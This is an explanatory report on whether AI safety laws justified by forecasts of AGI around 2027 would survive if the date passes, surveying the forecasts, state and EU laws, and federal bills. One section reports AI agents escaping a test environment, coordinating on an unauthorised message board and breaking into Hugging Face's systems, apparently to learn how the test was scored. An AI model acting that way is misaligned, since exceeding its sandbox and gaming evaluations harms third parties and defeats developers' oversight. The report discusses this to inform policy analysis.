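# Political durability of AI safety laws justified by imminent AGI

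## What it means for a law to rest on a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. Since 2024, several researchers and company heads have forecast that it may arrive around 2027, and some advocates of AI safety laws have based their case on that forecast.

The laws covered here put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report accidents, or let outsiders inspect its work. A present-capability justification for these duties is that existing systems already do harm, or plainly could. An imminent-AGI justification is that AGI will arrive within a few years, so a legislature that waits will act too late. If those years pass without AGI, opponents can ask why the law should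 remain.

### Why the forecasts gathered around 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024 and two months later published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". Its central argument is an extrapolation, which he summarised for a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). He argued that the computing power used for leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, and that better algorithms add about the same again, for combined growth of about tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling" gains, the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks. In his account, four years of such growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so another four years of growth would run to 2027.

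Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, highlighted his more concrete claim that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, to follow soon after, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. One reader could take "strikingly plausible" to mean a 20 percent chance and another a 70 percent chance. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected at the time that the date rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

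*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the year famous. Published in April 2025, it presents a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the decades after it. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster still thinks AGI will more likely than not come later, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove the forecast wrong.

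The forecasts behind *AI 2027* varied widely. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and cheaper. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028 (2026 to 2040), and three professional forecasters together gave 2033. Lifland later explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change".

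Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for hours, days or weeks through any interface a remote worker has. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine one appearing around 2027. He writes that such AI could be one to two years away but could also take considerably longer. He sees a "decent chance" that it arrives in one to two years and a very strong chance that it arrives within the next few. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave 2026 as the earliest date but also said it could take much longer.

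Hedges of this kind tend to get lost when forecasts are reported. Fortune (2026) reported the January essay as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied a confidence in 2027 that its members never had. The complaint is fair, but it may not help a law much, because voters and legislators are more likely to have seen the headline than the forecast's range of dates.

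### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough of their past median forecasts to show how their views changed. They use a demanding definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's list, and the April change comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

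| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |

In late 2025, Kokotajlo conceded that events were running somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and probably not this decade. But less than a year later, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They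 put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

A report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and judged that the company's models were improving at about twice the historical rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was behind most of the gain. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that the AI-driven speed-up was 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

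The new forecast is tentative. It relies on evidence from one company, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that humans still direct the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi finds the report alarming and unsurprising, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The forecast could also change again, since it moved two years later in 2025 and back again in 2026.

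Whether events are on schedule depends on what is measured. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. By their account, events are behind the scenario on most measured quantities but ahead of it on the one they now care about most.

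Amodei has changed his forecast little. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying trend had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin matters for a law with 2027 in its preamble, because the date could pass before AGI arrives.

Other forecasters are far from agreeing with any of this. Lee (2026) compares two of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" but does not define the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050.

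### Where a forecast can enter a law

Suppose a US state passes a Model Audit Act in 2026. The act requires every developer of a frontier model to hire an independent auditor once a year and send the results to the state's attorney general.

In one version, the forecast of AGI appears only in the campaign for the law. The sponsor tells a hearing that AGI may arrive in 2027 and newspapers repeat it, but the Act as passed contains only the duty to commission audits. If 2027 ends without AGI, the duty still applies and nothing in the Act is false, though opponents can quote the sponsor's speech.

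In another version, the legislature puts the forecast into its findings, the statements of fact or purpose that explain a statute. Section 1 reads, "The legislature finds that artificial general intelligence is likely to exist by the end of 2027." Section 2 contains the same audit duty. If 2027 ends without AGI, developers must still commission their audits, but opponents of the Act can point to an error in its findings.

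A third drafter puts the forecast into the operative text, the part that creates duties and powers. The Act might require audits only "once a developer has trained an artificial general intelligence". If no developer ever does, no audit takes place, even if the Act is never repealed. Or the Act might include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it: "This Act expires on 31 December 2027 unless the attorney general certifies that artificial general intelligence exists." Such a law can lapse without anyone acting to end it. Both wordings also require an official to decide what AGI is, and Amodei's definition, Kokotajlo's and the expert panel's could easily lead to three different conclusions about the same model.

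These versions can overlap, and a forecast can shape a law that never mentions it. If a legislature moves the first audit up to early 2027 because its members expect AGI that year, the forecast has changed an operative provision, although a reader of the statute would see only a deadline. Conversely, a sponsor may talk about AGI to draw an audience to a hearing, while the members who vote for the bill do so because of a fraud case the month before.

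### Five fates that can come apart

Suppose that 2027 has ended and the Model Audit Act is in trouble. The plainest outcome is repeal, in which the legislature strikes the Act from the books. Under dilution, the legislature keeps the Act's name but amends or delays it until its main duties are gone, for instance by letting developers audit themselves. Nonenforcement requires no vote, because the Act stays in force while the attorney general ignores every missing audit. Congress could also preempt the Act, which means displacing it with federal law. Finally, anyone can ridicule the Act, and it may become a common joke about the legislature's panic over AI.

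People who say that a law "will not survive" a missed forecast often fail to distinguish between repeal, ridicule, preemption and dilution, which can happen separately. A legislature can use a budget bill to repeal an Act that nobody ever mocked, and developers can keep filing their audits on time under an Act that has been mocked for a decade. If Congress preempts a state Act but writes the same annual audit into federal law, the state Act no longer applies and the audit requirement covers more developers than before. Dilution can leave an Act in force but remove its audit requirement.

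Durability is therefore better judged by whether the law remains on the books, whether it keeps its main duties, and whether officials enforce them. Counting only repeals would miss most of what can go wrong. Ridicule should be assessed separately, since it leaves the existing duties intact but may hurt the next bill. A law can also fail for reasons other than a missed forecast. If Congress preempts the Act in 2028 because companies dislike complying with a different rule in each state, the missed date may have contributed little, even if supporters of preemption often cite it.

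### Three ways the date could pass

These problems won't arise if AGI arrives in 2027 and everyone can see that it has. The November estimate from Lifland and colleagues implies a 35 to 65 percent chance that 2028 will begin without AGI, and the expert panel's numbers imply a far higher chance.

Progress might stall, with scores flattening, METR's doubled pace proving temporary, and forecasters moving their medians back to the 2030s or later. That would weaken every version of the Model Audit Act, probably most of all the one with a false sentence in its findings. A stall can also be deliberate. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump have opposed. The November forecast holds only if no substantial slowdown of that sort happens. If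 one does, supporters of the Act will credit the warning and opponents will call it groundless, and an uneventful 2027 would be consistent with both claims.

AGI might also fail to appear even as AI's progress and harms remain obvious. The 65 percent pace in Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading would produce something like a 2028 with no AGI under any strict definition, but with AI writing most of the code at the companies that build it. Autonomous AI agents already carried out several widely reported hacking attacks in 2026. After the vote, supporters of the Act could drop the forecast and defend audits by pointing to incidents, so that the justification becomes present capabilities instead of imminent AGI. The campaign version allows that change without difficulty, but an Act whose duties begin only with AGI does not, because developers would owe no audits in the year when people most wanted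 them.

People might also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, says the term made sense when AI systems were narrow but means less now that they are fairly general. Antena 3 reported his remark in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article on the previous winter's lengthened forecasts. Benaich's one-line forecast, "AGI 2027", shows how such a dispute could start. His report grades its own predictions every year. It rated two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and it graded predictions with several conditions on all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so Lee asks how anyone will grade it a year later.

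A written definition would not settle the matter either, because there are several. Suppose that in late 2027 a company releases a model that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but costs ten times as much to run as a person costs to employ. The model would meet Kokotajlo's definition of AGI but not the expert panel's, because it costs too much to run. The company could announce AGI and its critics could deny it, even if they agreed on all the test results.

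Under the trigger version of the Model Audit Act, an attorney general would have to choose a definition of AGI, and her choice would determine whether AGI had arrived. Under the campaign version, she would have nothing to decide, because developers would have to meet the audit requirement whether or not AGI had arrived. The public could still disagree about the forecast. In January 2028, supporters of the law could maintain that it had come true and opponents that it had failed, each citing the same model and the same test scores.

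## What AI laws and bills say about AGI and its date

Four real laws now put duties on developers similar to those in the imaginary Model Audit Act. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to large general-purpose models since August 2025. None of these laws gives a date for AGI or includes a duty that begins or ends when AGI arrives. The dated forecasts are in the campaigns for AI laws and in the findings of one Senate bill that has not become law.

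### California: sixteen findings and no deadline

California's SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of them concern the present. In one, the legislature notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public.

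The findings about the future are conditional. Finding (j) records a "concern that advanced artificial intelligence systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Under finding (n), models from smaller companies may one day become dangerous, and more legislation may then be needed. Both findings will still be true if 2027 ends without AGI. An opponent would have to show that the concern was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a predicted date has passed.

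SB 53's history may explain its caution. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and a state working group then wrote a report on frontier AI policy. Two of SB 53's findings cite that group or its report.

The act's duties apply to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An official can apply both tests without deciding what AGI is. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure ability, the act would cover a mediocre model trained above it but not a highly capable one trained below it.

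Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways, each possible for a system well short of AGI: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

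The drafters expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that only the legislature can adopt a change. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general do so by regulation. The first review is due as the forecast year begins, but it concerns whether the act still covers the right models. The act has no sunset clause.

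### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has ten sections, from definitions to rulemaking authority, but no findings section. The legislature's original version covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final version adopts California's coverage criteria instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

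Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, contains no findings. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the aim was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This is a kind of prediction, but she gave no year.

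All three states also share their main duties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists as a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports. The firm identifies one new duty in Illinois, the first US requirement that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits. Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

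The start dates in the Illinois law are the best evidence that it does not assume AGI will arrive in 2027. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only on 1 January 2028. A legislature that expected AGI in 2027 would be unlikely to put off the first audit until 2028. The delay may be meant to give companies and the state time to prepare, and some legislators may have believed the forecasts anyway. Still, nobody could cite this timetable as a failed prediction.

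Illinois has a looser arrangement than California for keeping its law current. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any updates to the act that it considers necessary. An earlier bill of the same name, which Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have required another department to review the definitions specifically.

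### The European Union's general-purpose rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has long recitals, the European counterpart of legislative findings. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term easily confused with AGI. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even if it doesn't match people at any of them. Today's chatbots run on such models.

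Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, some models will still meet it in 2028 whether progress speeds up or stops.

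Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The recitals list some futuristic-sounding risks to watch for, such as models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of human control, but give no year for any of them. The European Commission can change the computing threshold by delegated act, without a new law, so this threshold is easier to update than California's.

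These four laws do not fit neatly under either of the justifications set out earlier. Their justification does not depend on AGI, but they are not simply responses to harm that AI had already done. They mainly address a catastrophe that has not happened but could result from abilities that models may have now or acquire later. This justification has no deadline, but it could still lose support if decades pass without such a catastrophe, though more gradually than if a preamble became false on 1 January 2028.

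Some defences of these laws do not involve a catastrophe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument depends on AI continuing to change quickly, but not on its reaching human level by any particular date.

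### Bills that look further ahead

Bills that would do more than these laws tend to rely more on predictions about future AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their stated reasons include AI's advance toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains, which describes AGI without using the term, but they give no date for it. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, in case it seemed likely to arise.

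That programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Because the sunset date is fixed, nobody would have to certify whether AGI existed. But renewal would require a vote, so a missed AGI forecast could do more damage to this programme than to a law that stays in force by default.

Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), comes closer than any other legislative text to giving a dated forecast. It has more than two pages of findings, most of them quotations from company heads and scientists. They include a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, that AI will fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months". That period ends between March and September 2027 if counted from the draft's date of 24 March 2026. Dario Amodei forecasts that AI could displace half of entry-level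 white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Jim Farley of Ford forecasts the displacement of half of all white-collar jobs in the country within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent but gives no date.

These forecasts are about jobs and extinction, and none uses the term AGI, though an AI that had automated most white-collar work would come close to meeting the definition. The wording of the findings gives Sanders some protection. Congress would find that experts "have warned" of these things, and Suleyman will still have given his warning even if most office workers have their jobs in 2028. Opponents would quote the warning anyway, and few voters would care that Congress had reported the forecast rather than endorsed it.

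The bill's operative text contains no forecast. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers, including those above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs. The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products, share the gains with workers and protect communities near data centers. Unlike a law with a sunset clause, the moratorium would continue unless Congress acted, so opponents would still need the votes to lift it if Suleyman is wrong. Its conditions on electricity bills, climate and union jobs would also still appeal to people who had never worried about AGI, but a national halt would be much harder to defend on those grounds alone.

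Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is closer to what most people call AGI, since the AI only has to match human performance. A prosecutor might even argue that some existing models already meet it, depending on how "broad" is interpreted.

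The ban would be permanent and has no date. If superintelligence never arrives, the ban will never apply to anything, much like the version of the Model Audit Act that applies only once AGI arrives. But Sanders and Casar also propose an immediate pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. The pause would bind companies whose systems are nowhere near superintelligence, and the agency would keep checking models for dangerous abilities after the pause ended.

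The most developed federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains no forecast about AGI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It has no findings and no sunset clause. Its lightest duties would apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would have to publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits. For the largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, licensed outside organisations would assess whether their safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months.

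A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. In setting them, the official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. Those gains would be a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that. The provision therefore contains an assumption about how much computing power a dangerous model will require, but none about when AGI will arrive.

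The bill does use the word "imminent" where it gives the secretary of commerce power to issue emergency orders. The secretary could suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and to renew it the secretary would need a new written finding based on the facts at that time. If the alarm were mistaken, a company would lose some months of work, but the order would lapse without Congress having to repeal anything.

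An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, did contain a sunset clause, but it applied to preemption. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. ArcaMax also reported the three-year limit. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. Its preemption clause covers a narrower set of state rules but would last until Congress changed it.

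| Law or bill | What the findings or recitals say about the future | What triggers the duties | What would be left without the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic risks; no date | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Everything |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | No findings in the codified act | California's coverage | Everything |
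| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | No findings | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Everything |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules (enacted) | Systemic risks to watch for; no date | Being a general-purpose model; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Everything |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | AI is advancing toward human level; no date | 10^26 operations | The testing programme, with less reason to plan for superintelligence |
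| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (bill) | Quoted forecasts, some with periods of 12 months to a decade | Building or upgrading an AI data center | The halt, defended on energy, climate and labour grounds |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (announced) | No findings in the summary; no date | Superintelligence for the ban; advanced AI development for the pause | The pause and the agency, with a ban that may never apply |
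| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No findings | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Everything |

The enacted AI safety laws therefore do not rest on AGI arriving by 2027, at least as far as their texts go. That premise applies to advocacy, and the Moratorium Act is the only one of these bills that it fits at all closely. If 2027 passes without AGI, nothing in the text of SB 53 will need correcting. The enacted laws still face an indirect political risk, because voters may associate them with forecasts that their drafters left out.

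### The Hugging Face breach as a ground for legislation

In July 2026, supporters of regulation gained an argument that didn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which makes the episode more like cheating on an exam than a rebellion.

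When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, Representative Erin Houchin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. The breach gave the sponsors a better reason to pass the bill, but it cannot have inspired the bill as a whole, since they had already published the longer draft from which the bill grew.

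The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July, would make developers of advanced AI maintain a way to shut their systems down (*With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, from the Florida public radio station WLRN). In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited the Hugging Face attack as their example of AI systems that can launch cyberattacks without a human noticing. Their bill deals only with software that people already use, and would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways for organisations to find, track and control the AI agents on their systems.

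The breach also exposes a gap in the enacted laws. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Illinois uses the same wording, so stolen data alone would not qualify. A company might still have to report such a breach under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control over a frontier model would count. Supporters can argue for that change by citing what happened in July, without mentioning 2027.

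The same event supports a ban on superintelligence much less directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, uses the breach as its leading example. It quotes the agents' messages to one another and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. It also says the three companies have done little to honour their promises to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards. These past events make a fair case for supervising the companies. To justify a permanent ban, Sanders and Casar also have to persuade people of a forecast, that much more capable systems are coming and that nobody will be able to control them. The breach makes this forecast easier to believe but doesn't settle it.

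## The case that missed dates will discredit the laws

In 2023, as leading scientists and company heads signed public warnings about AI, one writer who shared their concern asked the others to imagine 2028. The writer thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away. In that scenario, people in 2028 would have seen AI's benefits and some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look rather silly. The real danger would only then be approaching, and politicians who felt foolish about the first warning would be harder to persuade with a second.

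This is a worry about timing, and it doesn't assume that AI is safe. Applied to legislation, it becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Advocates win support for a law by saying that AGI will arrive by a certain date.
2. The date passes without AGI.
3. People notice.
4. They hold the mistake against the law as well as against the forecasters.
5. The law loses support, so a legislature repeals or dilutes it, or officials stop enforcing it.

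Each step depends on the earlier ones. If each had an 80 percent chance once those had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance. That risk is still serious for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe, so supporters of AI laws have reason to plan for it even if they doubt every step of the argument.

### What people will remember

No enacted AI safety law gives a date for AGI, so the argument depends on what people remember of the campaigns. Commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post proposing that people worried about AI take stock in 2028, disagreed about this. One objected that 2028 was the wrong year, because most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and around 80 percent of recorded predictions would still be open in 2028. Another replied that the public had mostly heard the early dates. "Situational Awareness"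 and *AI 2027* each had its own website, and *AI 2027* also had animations and a YouTube video. The first commenter accepted that coverage favoured very short timelines. He expected many people to think forecasters had confidently predicted such timelines, and to hold it against the forecasters later.

AGI forecasts span many years, so they probably won't all fail at once. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. But a legislator defending an audit requirement in January 2028 will probably have to answer for a famous forecast whose date has passed.

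People can also fault a campaign for missing a date it never gave. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Milton Mueller's research group replied in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that, three years after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, "humans are still around". The letter had not predicted that humanity would be gone by 2026 or by any other date. Leaving dates out may therefore protect a campaign less than its organisers hope.

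The group's argument depended little on the remark, however. The group mainly objected that a pause would need every major government and company to comply, and that nobody could enforce it against a powerful state that refused. That objection would apply equally if AGI were a month away. Opponents of regulation have used missed dates in other disputes too, and a later section examines how much those dates contributed.

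### Whether progress will keep the alarm credible

Several readers of the 2023 warning doubted that anyone would feel deceived. One replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would sense that more was coming. The original writer conceded that this was a strong counterargument and rated it plausible to likely. Another reader thought that personal assistants, AI companions and automated work would keep people taking AI seriously even if research stagnated.

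Others answered that impressive products could have the opposite effect. People who enjoyed AI and saw little harm from it might conclude that those who issued the warnings had slowed it down for no reason. Visible harms might not build support for the laws either, because a public angry about job losses and misinformation could demand rules on those subjects rather than testing of frontier models.

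Events since then partly favour the optimistic readers. AI has advanced quickly, and legislators can now cite the Hugging Face breach. But the breach killed nobody, so someone who had expected the catastrophe described in the 2023 warnings could still call them exaggerated. If progress stalls in 2027, the optimists' reply would be much weaker. Researchers have tested experimentally whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, in settings such as weather warnings, and this report covers that evidence later.

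### From the forecasters to the law

By the end of 2024, before any of the famous predicted dates had arrived, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose was already describing a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates, in which people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. An AI safety writer who thought this unfair asked Twitter users for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and none of the replies contained one.

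The writer admitted that the search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers were mostly sympathetic. The search also took place before *AI 2027* came out. Anyone repeating it in 2028 would probably have more to find.

It did turn up proposals that had aged badly. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, put models trained with at least 10^23 operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. At least one freely downloadable model had already passed that level. The report recommended outside audits for such models and a commitment to withdraw any that a developer couldn't show to be trustworthy. The writer replied that a proposal to regulate models above some threshold is not a prediction that they will cause a disaster. This is correct, since people buy fire insurance without expecting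 a fire. But critics often treat the two as the same, so a statute can be vulnerable even if it contains no forecast. If dozens of harmless models pass California's computing threshold, opponents can call the threshold a false alarm. The writer also conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity didn't emerge within ten years, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf.

Whether people would then blame the laws is much less certain. One participant in the 2023 discussion had the casual impression that anti-nuclear activists have kept their audience since the 1960s even though no nuclear war has occurred. Another said that supporters of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, suffered no serious consequences even though, in this participant's view, their specific predictions about its repeal were almost entirely wrong. Both examples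 concern activists' reputations, which can survive even if a law does not. The population forecasts of the 1960s and the missed deadlines in climate politics are better tests because both involved policies that governments could keep or drop.

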